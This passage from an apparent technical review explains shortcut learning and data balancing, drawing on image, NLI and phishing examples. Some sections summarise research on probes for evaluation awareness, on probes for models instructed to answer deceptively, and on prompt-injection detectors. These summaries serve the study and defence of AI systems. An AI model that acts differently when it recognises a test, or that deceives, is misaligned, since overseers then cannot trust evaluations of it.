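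Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as a test. The first probe's failure is unsurprising because the prompts resemble requests from real users. The second probe was meant to recognise tests in any format, but it also failed on these prompts, which were the only test prompts from new sources. A fairer trial would use several sources in every cell and hold some of them out of training.

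In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) later asked 32 language models to judge which prompts in Devbunova's four cells were tests. The best model had an AUC of 0.622. The version of Llama 3.1 that Devbunova had probed scored 0.491, no better than guessing, although it had reached 0.644 on ordinary transcripts. It recognised most benchmark questions as tests, but it also judged nearly all user requests in benchmark format to be tests.

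A probe on the model's activations thus separated the classes almost perfectly, while the model's answers did not separate them at all. Nayan and colleagues think that models represent the difference between tests and real use without expressing it. As evidence, they trained probes on one set of questions about testing and deployment, and the AUC stayed at or above 0.98 on reworded versions of held-out questions. But the reworded questions came from the same set, so those probes may also have used something specific to it.

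Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across models, and only 1 of the 15 correlations between them was significant. In particular, how well a probe worked on a model correlated only weakly (−0.11) with how well the model itself could recognise a test.

### Balancing the standard benchmarks

There is less doubt about what the labels mean in image benchmarks such as Waterbirds, where researchers have tried several ways of balancing the training data. Upsampling, an alternative to subsampling, keeps every example but draws from the small cells more often, so that each cell makes up an equal share of training. In Waterbirds, an image from the smallest cell (56 images) then appears about 62 times as often as one from the largest (3,498). Reweighting multiplies the loss on examples from small cells instead of repeating them, which has the same effect on average.

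Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, adjusts the weights during training. It tries to minimise the loss in whichever cell is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L_g$ for the average loss in cell $g$. After each step, the method gives more weight to cells with a high loss. But a large network can memorise every cell, which brings the worst training loss close to zero even if the network uses the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited memorisation by penalising large weights and stopping training early. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each cell's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the cell and $C$ is a constant. In Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the smallest cell as for the largest.

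Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods on four benchmarks. Accuracy in the worst cell was:

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Upsampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
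| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Subsampling did about as well as more elaborate methods on three of the four datasets, even though it kept only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and about 5,500 of the 162,770 in CelebA. The exception was MultiNLI, where the cue is a negation word in the second sentence. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one, so subsampling to balance the combinations of label and cue discards more than 95% of the data.

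Ordinary training scored 85.5% on Waterbirds in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments but only 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues'. Much of the difference probably comes from how Idrissi and colleagues chose their models. For every method, they tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the model with the highest worst-cell accuracy on validation data, which is set aside for such choices. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the worst-cell accuracy of ordinary training, averaged over the four benchmarks, fell by 15.6 points, whereas balancing by subsampling had raised it by only 5.3 points. A developer who can label cues in only a few hundred examples may therefore do better to use them for choosing between models than for training.

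### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) proposed deep feature reweighting, a remedy that takes less computation. They assumed that a network trained on unbalanced data still computes the intended feature, but that its last layer, which combines the features into a prediction, gives the cue too much weight. They froze the rest of the network and retrained only the last layer on a small balanced dataset. The results were similar to those of Group DRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) provides some support for the assumption. On Waterbirds, subsampling improved worst-cell accuracy even for classifiers that used only a few of a network's strongest features.

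If the assumption holds, a shortcut is mostly a fault in how the network weighs its features, and the network can easily learn the intended rule. But gradient starvation, described earlier, can prevent a network from learning the intended feature at all. Most of the networks in these experiments started from large-scale pretraining, so they may have learned the feature before they encountered the cue.

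### How the details change the outcome

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained models for longer and did not choose the best point to stop. They balanced only the classes, a weaker measure that needs no labels for the cue. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and reweighting raised worst-cell accuracy at first, but it then collapsed until it was no better than that of models trained on unbalanced data. They believe the models memorised the rare examples, which appeared repeatedly in training.

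Subsampling avoided the collapse but lowered accuracy in the worst cell on Waterbirds. That dataset has 3.31 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so equalising the classes means discarding about 70% of the landbirds, which reduces the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. In CelebA, the rare cell (blond men) belongs to the smaller class, so all 1,387 of its images are kept and their share of the data more than triples. LaBonte and colleagues also tried discarding part of the larger class and upsampling the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. This did better than any single method on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but not on CelebA.

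Rare cells can be much smaller than this in practice. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several remedies on training sets of 800 images in which the cue agreed with the label 98% of the time. That left 8 images in each of the two conflicting cells, and 2 in the validation data. They also used a real medical dataset of ovarian follicles, in which the smallest cell had 93 training images. Accuracy in the worst cell was:

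| Task (cue) | Before correction | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | New images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (strength of a watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of follicles (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

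Retraining the last layer achieved little on the first four tasks. The balanced set contained only 32 images, all of which the network had already seen in training. The network usually classified them all correctly, so the loss was near zero and there was almost no gradient to change the weights. On the follicles, the network started with 81.6% accuracy on a balanced set of 372 images, so it still had errors to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended using images the network had not seen, but Delzer and Bender wanted every method to work with the same data. Their networks also started from random weights, so some may never have learned the intended feature well.

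Accuracy in a cell with 2 validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender consider model selection unreliable under these conditions, and some methods did better with less accurate cell labels.

The last column shows counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method Bender helped develop. An image generator alters a training image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. These images mostly belong to the conflicting cells, so the method adds new examples to those cells instead of repeating the old ones. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the teacher was a network trained on balanced data that the other methods did not have. A developer would need a person who can judge the images to act as the teacher.

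### Counterfactual text

Writers can add the combinations of features and labels missing from a text dataset by editing existing examples. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowd workers to change each text as little as possible while reversing its label. The resulting minimal pairs are called counterfactually augmented data. For natural language inference, the workers edited 1,700 SNLI examples in several ways, for a total of 8,300.

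This dataset contained weaker cues than SNLI, but models trained on it did not generalise better. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained one version of RoBERTa on its 8,300 examples and another on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. The two versions were about equally accurate on the more varied texts of MultiNLI. Training on only the 1,700 original examples gave worse results, so adding the edited examples helped, but no more than adding ordinary ones.

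On one test, RoBERTa did worse after training on the counterfactual data than after training on either of the other sets. The second sentence of every pair in this test had "and false is not true" added to it, which introduces a negation without changing the label. Huang and colleagues suspect that the workers often reversed a label by adding a negation, which would strengthen a cue that SNLI already had. They also note that edited texts repeat much of the original wording. The counterfactual dataset had only about 70% as many distinct four-word phrases as the ordinary one.

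Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that models can learn to ignore relevant words that workers leave unedited. Suppose a caption says that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza. A worker can make "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" appears in both versions, so it carries no information about the label in this pair. But changing "two" to "three" would also have made the sentence false. If workers always edit the verb, a model can learn that numbers do not affect the label.

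The same could happen with the Hartwell e-mails. A filter trained only on pairs that differ in the account number could learn to check that number and ignore a forged address, even though checking the address is part of the intended rule for detecting phishing. Minimal pairs balance every feature the writer leaves unchanged, including features that are part of the intended rule.

Joshi and He calculate when this loss outweighs the benefit, using a linear model with unlimited data. They describe the strength of the intended features by a vector of length 1 and assume that the cue is equally strong. If $\mu_1$ is the part of the vector that belongs to the features the workers edit, training on the pairs gives a worse model than ordinary training when

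$$\lVert\mu_1\rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77$$

"Worse" here means further from the ideal model on data where the cue is unrelated to the label. Removing the cue's influence therefore helps in this model only if the edits cover more than about three quarters of the intended signal.

Joshi and He then sorted the crowd workers' edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples of one type at a time. The accuracies on different types of edit were:

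| Trained on | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs made by replacing words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs made by inserting words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one kind of pair improved accuracy on that kind of edit and lowered it on the other two. When Joshi and He combined more types of edit without enlarging the training set, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. A designer should therefore vary which part of the rule decides the label, by writing some pairs that differ in the account, some in the sender's address and some in the request.

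### Counterfactuals written by models

Language models can produce varied edits cheaply. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) presents a method that allows larger changes than a minimal edit. In judging the sentiment of reviews, classifiers trained on its texts did better on most unfamiliar datasets than classifiers trained on Kaushik and colleagues' crowd-written edits. Classifiers trained on the crowd-written edits did better on tests that people had also written by editing. *CoBA* (2025) describes a way to counter several biases at once. A program breaks a text into simple statements and changes some of them, then a language model writes a new text from the result. The paper reports better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

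In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) looked for two-word phrases in SNLI that were strongly associated with one label, such as "nobody is", which always indicated a contradiction. A language model then edited the first sentence of each pair to change the label, leaving the second sentence as it was. For example, adding "inside" to a caption about boys jumping on a trampoline makes "The boys are outside" false. Each phrase therefore occurred equally often with the old label and with a new one. He kept only the edits that two language models both accepted.

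Román Jaimes fine-tuned a small language model on 14,631 of these pairs. To keep it from forgetting what it had learned, he mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples and drew new ones for each pass through the data. Pair accuracy rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The improvement on pairs is too large to be due to chance, and it shows that the model relied less on the kind of phrase these pairs concentrate on. But the 468 test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs and concentrated on the same kind of phrase, so he would have needed pairs from another source to find out whether the model had become better at inference.

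### Harmless prompts with trigger words

Prompt-injection detectors offer a chance to compare the two kinds of test. In *CAPTURE* (2025), Kholkar and Ahuja used the language model GPT-4o to fill both of a detector's conflicting cells. It wrote harmless prompts that contained trigger words from NotInject, the test of over-sensitive detectors described earlier, and it reworded attacks to avoid the usual triggers. Kholkar and Ahuja added these prompts to the datasets behind InjecGuard and trained a separate detector, called CaptureGuard, for each of three topics. On new prompts written in the same way, the error rates were:

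| Topic | InjecGuard: attacks missed | InjecGuard: harmless prompts flagged | CaptureGuard: attacks missed | CaptureGuard: harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 99.8% | 99.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Films | 100.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Python code | 35.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

On stocks and films, InjecGuard misclassified nearly every prompt of both kinds. A detector that relied only on trigger words would make the same errors, since only the harmless prompts were designed to contain those words. But mixed-up labels in the test would also explain the errors, and the results for Python code don't fit such a simple rule.

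CaptureGuard made almost no mistakes on the new test prompts, but it was only 79.0% accurate on NotInject, compared with 87.3% for InjecGuard, even though CaptureGuard's training data contained NotInject's trigger words. GPT-4o had written both the training prompts and the new test prompts, on the same topics and with the same three-part structure. Kholkar and Ahuja had taught the detector to handle trigger words in prompts with that structure, and only part of the skill carried over to prompts with a different one.

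### Varying the style of deceptive answers

Balanced training did carry over to unseen forms of a cue in a study of deception probes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to tell whether a language model had answered a factual question honestly or had been instructed to answer falsely. The probes were nearly perfect on plain answers. When Kumar also told the models to write in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, the average AUC on the largest model fell to 0.485, no better than guessing.

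Kumar then added honest and deceptive answers in four of the styles to the training data, so that none of these styles indicated the label. The new probe's AUC on the other four styles, which were not in its training data, averaged 0.983 for the largest model and 0.979 for a smaller one. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the original failure.

The largest model's figures support only part of that conclusion, because Kumar also switched to a different layer for the second experiment. On the four unseen styles, a probe trained only on plain answers had an AUC of 0.485 at the old layer and 0.921 at the new one, so the change of layer accounts for most of the recovery. Varied training still helped considerably, reducing the remaining error (1 − AUC) from 0.079 to 0.017.

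It is less clear that the probes detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. Probes trained on plain answers separated these examples from honest ones as well as they separated real lies, with an AUC of at least 0.998 in both cases. The probes apparently responded to the instruction, which was in every example labelled deceptive and in no honest one. Varying the style does not remove that correlation. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of lying, a researcher would need examples of models lying without being told to.

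## What happens when a cue escapes the balancing?

Kumar balanced the style of the answers, but the instruction to lie still accompanied every answer labelled deceptive. Any balanced dataset can contain a leftover cue like this, because balancing removes only the cues the designer listed. A model that uses some other cue can score equally well in every cell.

Suppose the made-up set of 400 e-mails is balanced for urgency, but one language model wrote all 200 phishing e-mails and employees wrote all 200 legitimate ones. Urgency carries no information about the label, while the author determines it. A filter that recognises the language model's style 97% of the time would score about as follows (in %):

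| Test e-mails | Urgent phishing | Urgent legitimate | Calm phishing | Calm legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same authors as in training | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Authors exchanged | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, the filter looks excellent, with 97% worst-group accuracy and no gap between aligned and conflicting e-mails. In the second row, people wrote the phishing e-mails and the language model drafted the legitimate ones. In use, this filter would let through phishing e-mails that a fraudster wrote himself and would flag a payment reminder that a bookkeeper had asked a chatbot to tidy up.

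An accuracy of 97% is realistic for recognising an author. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a classifier identified which of five chatbots had written a reply 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Matching the replies' length and format barely reduces accuracy. In a test on four smaller models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models were asked for one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they were asked for plain text. Shuffling the words of each reply also made little difference, which means that much of a model's style lies in which words it uses.

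Minimal pairs remove this cue if the same author writes both e-mails in each pair. They don't help if a designer takes real e-mails from employees and has a language model write a fraudulent partner for each.

### Balancing one of several cues

A filter can use both urgency and style, and balancing one may change how it uses the other. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Each image shows a car against a background with another object beside it, and the classifier has to tell urban cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have rural backgrounds and rural objects, such as cows, at the same rates. The two cues vary independently, so both conflict with the label in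 0.25% of images.

Li and colleagues balanced the training data by subsampling, for either cue or for both. The resulting accuracies were:

| Balanced for | Images mixed as in training | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
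| Both cues | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing for the object solved the problem with objects, but accuracy on images with a conflicting background fell from 82.3% to 32.9%. A developer who listed only the object would see near-perfect results in every listed cell. Balancing for both cues made accuracy much more even but required discarding about 99% of the images, which is probably why accuracy on the usual mixture fell to 71.1%.

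Lost data can't explain the whole effect. Group DRO keeps every image and adjusts the weights, but when Li and colleagues gave it labels only for the object, its accuracy on conflicting backgrounds was also lower than that of ordinary training (64.3% compared with about 82%).

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a mathematical explanation. In a simple linear model, each feature has a strength $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of training examples in which it agrees with the label. The model classifies an example correctly if

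$$s_{\text{rule}} + \sum_{\text{aligned cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflicting cues}} s_j > 0$$

Randomising a cue in the training data removes it from both sums and leaves the other strengths unchanged. Suppose the intended feature agrees with the label in 95% of e-mails, urgency in 90% and the author's style in 98%, giving strengths of 2.9, 2.2 and 3.9. When a person writes an urgent phishing e-mail, its style points to the wrong answer, but the total is 2.9 + 2.2 − 3.9 = 1.2, so the filter still catches it. After the designer balances urgency, the total is 2.9 − 3.9 = −1.0, and the filter misses the same e-mail.

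The filter in this example has lost a second cue that happened to point to the right answer, but it gives style no more weight than before. For a calm phishing e-mail by the same person, the total rises from −3.2 to −1.0, which is closer to correct but still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, balancing another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other cells. The UrbanCars figures fit this pattern. Balancing one cue raised the lowest accuracy from 28.4% to 56.2% or 30.7%, depending on the cue, while accuracy elsewhere fell.

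Alavi also tested the theory on photographs of birds with two cues, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted. Randomising both cues gave a worst-group accuracy of 98.2%. Accuracy can fall much further when more cues are left unrandomised. Alavi randomised four of eight cues planted in pictures of cats and dogs, and the network did not learn to ignore the other four. Its accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only some of those four conflicted.

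In other experiments the side effect is small. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that removes a cue from a trained classifier's internal states instead of from its training data. On UrbanCars, removing the background cue this way reduced the classifier's measured reliance on it from 1.00 to 0.16, while measured reliance on the object rose only to 1.05.

#### A cue nobody had listed

Li and colleagues planted the cues in UrbanCars, but they also found one in ImageNet, which researchers had used for years. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, probably because carton factories had put their names on the photographs. None of the carton images in the validation set has a watermark, so the usual test could not reveal that models associated watermarks with cartons.

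To measure the effect, the researchers made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a similar watermark on every image. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4% over all classes, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark had less effect on larger models and models trained on other data, but it affected all of them. One version of CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, gained 12 points in accuracy on cartons. Its training images also include watermarked images of cartons.

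Li and colleagues report that reducing one cue in ImageNet often increased reliance on another. For example, varying the texture of the training images increased the watermark's benefit to accuracy on cartons from 30 to 36 points. This evidence is weaker than that from UrbanCars. The validation set has only 50 images of cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three images.

#### What later methods achieve

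Li and colleagues proposed training a separate last layer for each known cue, using images with that cue altered. Another classifier then estimates which cue is unusual in a new image and gives more weight to the corresponding layer. Accuracy on UrbanCars was 96.7% for the usual mixture and 90.8% when both cues conflicted. The method needs no cue labels for individual images, but the designer has to know which cues to alter.

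Alavi's method, PEEL, looks for the cues itself. It alters a suspected cue, measures how much the model's scores change, and retrains the model on altered images if the change is large. The following table compares worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars for several methods that Alavi tested:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.0% |
| PEEL with images altered by a generative model | 72.0% |
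| Group DRO, with cue labels | 80.5% |
| Last layer retrained, with cue labels | 86.9% |
| PEEL with exact alterations | 94.1% |

UrbanCars images can be altered exactly because they are assembled from separate parts. For most photographs, a designer would need a generative model, and the one Alavi used often failed to change the cue. Across three datasets of this kind, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the background from one type to the other. Better image editors would probably raise the 72.0%.

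Alavi found that when eight cues all pointed to the same answer, changing one rarely changed the network's verdict, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed verdicts found no cues in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the score found all eight. This finding also applies to text, so a developer who rewrites urgent e-mails calmly should compare the filter's scores before and after, even if every verdict stays the same. After balancing urgency, the developer should measure accuracy again for every other cue, including combinations in which cues conflict.

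### Cues that rewriting adds

Balancing can create a new cue. NEST-Phish has only 8 urgent legitimate e-mails, and a designer might ask a language model to write 92 more. Only urgent legitimate e-mails would then have that model's style. A filter could learn that urgent e-mails are phishing unless they have this style, and it would correctly classify nearly all urgent e-mails in both classes.

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) took more care than this but still introduced a cue. They wanted to use steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activations, to make a model warmer without making it more inclined to agree with users. They collected 1,000 prompts with five replies each, ranging from very cold to very warm. All five replies to a prompt were supposed to give the same facts and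 advice. The same model wrote all five, so authorship could not reveal the label.

The researchers also tried to control length, because curt replies seem cold and considerate ones tend to be longer. But the very warm reply was still longer than the very cold one for 79.5% of the prompts, by 7.7 words on average. For steering and evaluation, they presented the two replies as options A and B. A model that always picked the longer reply would therefore appear to choose warmth about four times in five.

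This leak would have looked minor in a check that ignored the pairing. A classifier that sorted individual replies into cold, neutral and warm using only their word counts was right 48.3% of the time, compared with 40% for always giving the most common label. Some questions need longer answers than others, which hides a small difference in length between replies to the same question. Designers of paired datasets should therefore also count how often the longer text in a pair has each label. When the classifier used seven surface features, including punctuation and pronouns, its accuracy rose to 65.6%.

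The control on agreement worked better. In 503 cases the reply was supposed to contradict the user, and a language model that checked the replies without seeing their labels found none that endorsed the user's mistake. Length was harder to control because people express coldness partly through brevity. Removing the length difference completely could also remove some of what the researchers wanted to measure.

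#### Swimming pools and other habits

Language models can introduce much stronger cues when nobody controls their wording. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. The models wrote one sentence per label for every photo caption, so the captions carried no information about the labels.

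Classifiers that never saw the captions could still predict the labels, with 86% to 96% accuracy on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on the crowd workers'. GPT-4 often described people "swimming in a pool", which contradicts almost any caption. The phrase appeared more than 10,000 times, and roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions mentioned swimming. Mistral often described people "sitting on a bench". For each of the three models, a simple classifier exceeded 60% accuracy using only ten words.

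In phishing data, the equivalent might be a language model that makes every fraudulent request about gift cards. People may also share a habit, such as adding a negation to reverse a label, as crowd workers apparently did in the counterfactual version of SNLI.

Using a second language model would solve only part of the problem. Proebsting and Poliak found that classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on those written by people, so the models' sentences apparently share some patterns. Passing every text through the same rewriting model does not hide its origin either. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a classifier still identified the original source more than 90% of the time after another model had rephrased the replies.

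#### Treating every cell alike

A designer can avoid many of these cues by applying the same procedure to every cell. If a language model rewrites calm legitimate e-mails as urgent ones, it should also rewrite phishing e-mails in both tones. Some e-mails in each cell should get a sham rewrite, which changes the wording but keeps the tone. The model's style then occurs equally often with each label and each tone.

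Sham edits are also useful in testing. Alavi first compared the effect of altering a suspected cue with the effect of slight changes to an image. This test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 sham edits, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. When he used sham edits as the comparison instead, false confirmations fell to zero. Similarly, when a language model rewrites an urgent e-mail in a calm tone, the rewriting itself may change a filter's score. The developer can measure that effect by having the model rewrite the e-mail but keep it urgent.

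Rewriting can also alter the part that decides the label. If a model makes a legitimate payment request more urgent and accidentally changes the account number, the e-mail becomes fraudulent but keeps the label "legitimate". Alavi simulated such mistakes in the bird photographs by pasting in a bird of the wrong class. When only the background had been randomised, mistakes in 5% of the edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. PEEL therefore audits a small random sample of the edits that passed the automatic check and discards a whole type of edit if too many of the sampled ones are wrong.

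### The source of the data

Examples carry traces of the collection they came from, even if nobody rewrites them. *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026) reports that a phishing classifier treated "enron", "vince" and "houston" as strong signs of a legitimate e-mail. The words came from the energy company Enron's e-mail archive, the source of some of the legitimate mail. Deleting them would not be enough if the rest of the archive also has a recognisable style, as with the news articles described earlier. The same problem made it hard to tell whether the probes for evaluation awareness had learned the purpose of the examples or their source.

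Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters for detectors of malicious prompts. He combined 18 public datasets into a set of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained probes on the activations of four language models. He tested the probes with ordinary cross-validation, in which the training and test portions both contain examples from every dataset. He also used leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which he trained a probe on all datasets but one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset.

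For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. A malicious prompt therefore scored below a benign one in about 9% of comparisons, up from 0.4%. For the other three models, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.17.

A classifier given features extracted from Llama's activations identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two similar ones, six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising any of those eleven is enough to know the label.

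The other six datasets contain both classes, so recognising the dataset doesn't settle the label, but a gap remained there too. Fomin leaves out one dataset that is 95% malicious and reports an average loss of 12.5 points of accuracy on the other five. For four of them, he also compares accuracy on the dataset's official test examples with accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training:

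| Dataset | Other examples from it in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little. But a probe could clearly learn something from jayavibhav and qualifire that it did not learn from the other datasets. This may be a cue specific to each dataset, such as a topic that occurs mostly in its attacks. The makers of the datasets may also disagree about which prompts are malicious. The deepset prompts were hard to classify in both tests, so their low score is weak evidence about shortcuts.

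#### Why reweighting does not close the gap

Fomin tried seven remedies, including balancing the classes, giving small datasets more weight and balancing the types of attack. Their effects on average accuracy on held-out datasets ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points. Balancing the classes had almost no effect, which is unsurprising because they were already nearly equal.

A more basic limitation of reweighting is that it can't supply missing examples. If we group examples by label and source, 11 of the 17 datasets have an empty cell. For example, AdvBench has no benign prompts and Enron has no malicious ones. To fill those cells, someone has to write or collect harmless requests in the style of AdvBench and attacks that look like Enron e-mails.

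Fomin also tried to remove information about the source from the activations by deleting the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one held-out dataset of attacks, fell by 34.4 on another and fell slightly overall. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify an attack. When all the e-mails from one source are attacks, a method that uses only the activations has little basis for separating information about the source from information about the attack.

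The gap is good evidence that ordinary cross-validation exaggerates performance, but it doesn't directly measure shortcut use, because holding out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack. Fomin found 14 features that lost at least half their weight when a single dataset was missing from training, which suggests that they were shortcuts. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.001, apparently because other features took their place, and he doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The AUC of 0.912 also combines scores from many separately trained probes, and those scores may not be on quite the same scale.

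### Testing on a new source and a new author

A developer can catch many unlisted cues by testing a filter on e-mails from a source and an author not used in its training. The filter that recognised one language model's style would fail this test if people had written the new phishing e-mails, even if the developer had never considered style as a cue.

The new source should contain both phishing and legitimate e-mails, and enough of each to fill the cells for urgency. If it contains only phishing, a filter that flags everything will score 100%. It should also differ in how its makers collected and labelled the e-mails. Fomin notes that leave-one-dataset-out testing still overstates performance when the datasets share a method. For example, his probes detected 71.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when he held out one of the two at a time, but only 44.6% when he held out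 both.

The new e-mails should not all come from another language model, because language models share some writing patterns. A better test set would include both phishing and legitimate e-mails, written by people and by a model that played no part in the training data. The developer also has to keep these e-mails out of any decisions about the filter, such as when to stop training or what score should trigger a warning, because otherwise their source is no longer new.

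Accuracy on one held-out source is not enough to predict accuracy on another. In Fomin's tests with Llama 3.1, accuracy on held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on a collection of harmless instructions. The results also depended on the language model. A probe on Llama detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while a probe on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion parameters, detected none. Developers should therefore hold out each source in turn and report every result alongside the average.

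If accuracy falls on a new source, the developer can train a second filter on part of that source and test it on the rest. If the second filter also scores low, that suggests the e-mails are difficult or badly labelled. If it scores well, the source contains something learnable that the first filter missed, which could be either the intended rule or a new cue. To find out which, the developer can write minimal pairs in the style of the new source and test both filters on them.

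## What goes wrong even when the known cues are balanced?

Suppose a designer has identified every surface cue and balanced them all. A model then gains nothing by using any of them, but it may still fail to learn the intended rule.

### Failing to find the rule

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, gave small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. The share of aligned training examples ranged from 50%, where the shortcut carries no information, to 90%. They trained each network 30 times from different starting points and counted the runs in which it at some point classified all 2,048 conflicting test examples correctly:

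| Network | 50% aligned | 70% aligned | 90% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 attention head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 layer, 2 attention heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 layers, 1 attention head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 layers, 2 attention heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that combine information from different positions in the list. The network with two layers and two heads never learned the rule from balanced data, but it learned it in 23 of 30 runs when 90% of the examples were aligned. The one-layer networks did not benefit from imbalance.

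In Chou and Hoang's explanation, when 90% of the examples are aligned, the network soon learns the shortcut, and the gradient from those examples fades. The conflicting examples, which the network still gets wrong, keep producing large gradients. In the largest network, the average gradient from conflicting examples was about 17 times that from aligned ones at the end of this training, whereas the two were about equal after balanced training. Chou and Hoang suggest that this difference in gradients makes a two-layer network reorganise, with room for the rule in the second layer. A one-layer network doesn't have that room, so it keeps using the shortcut.

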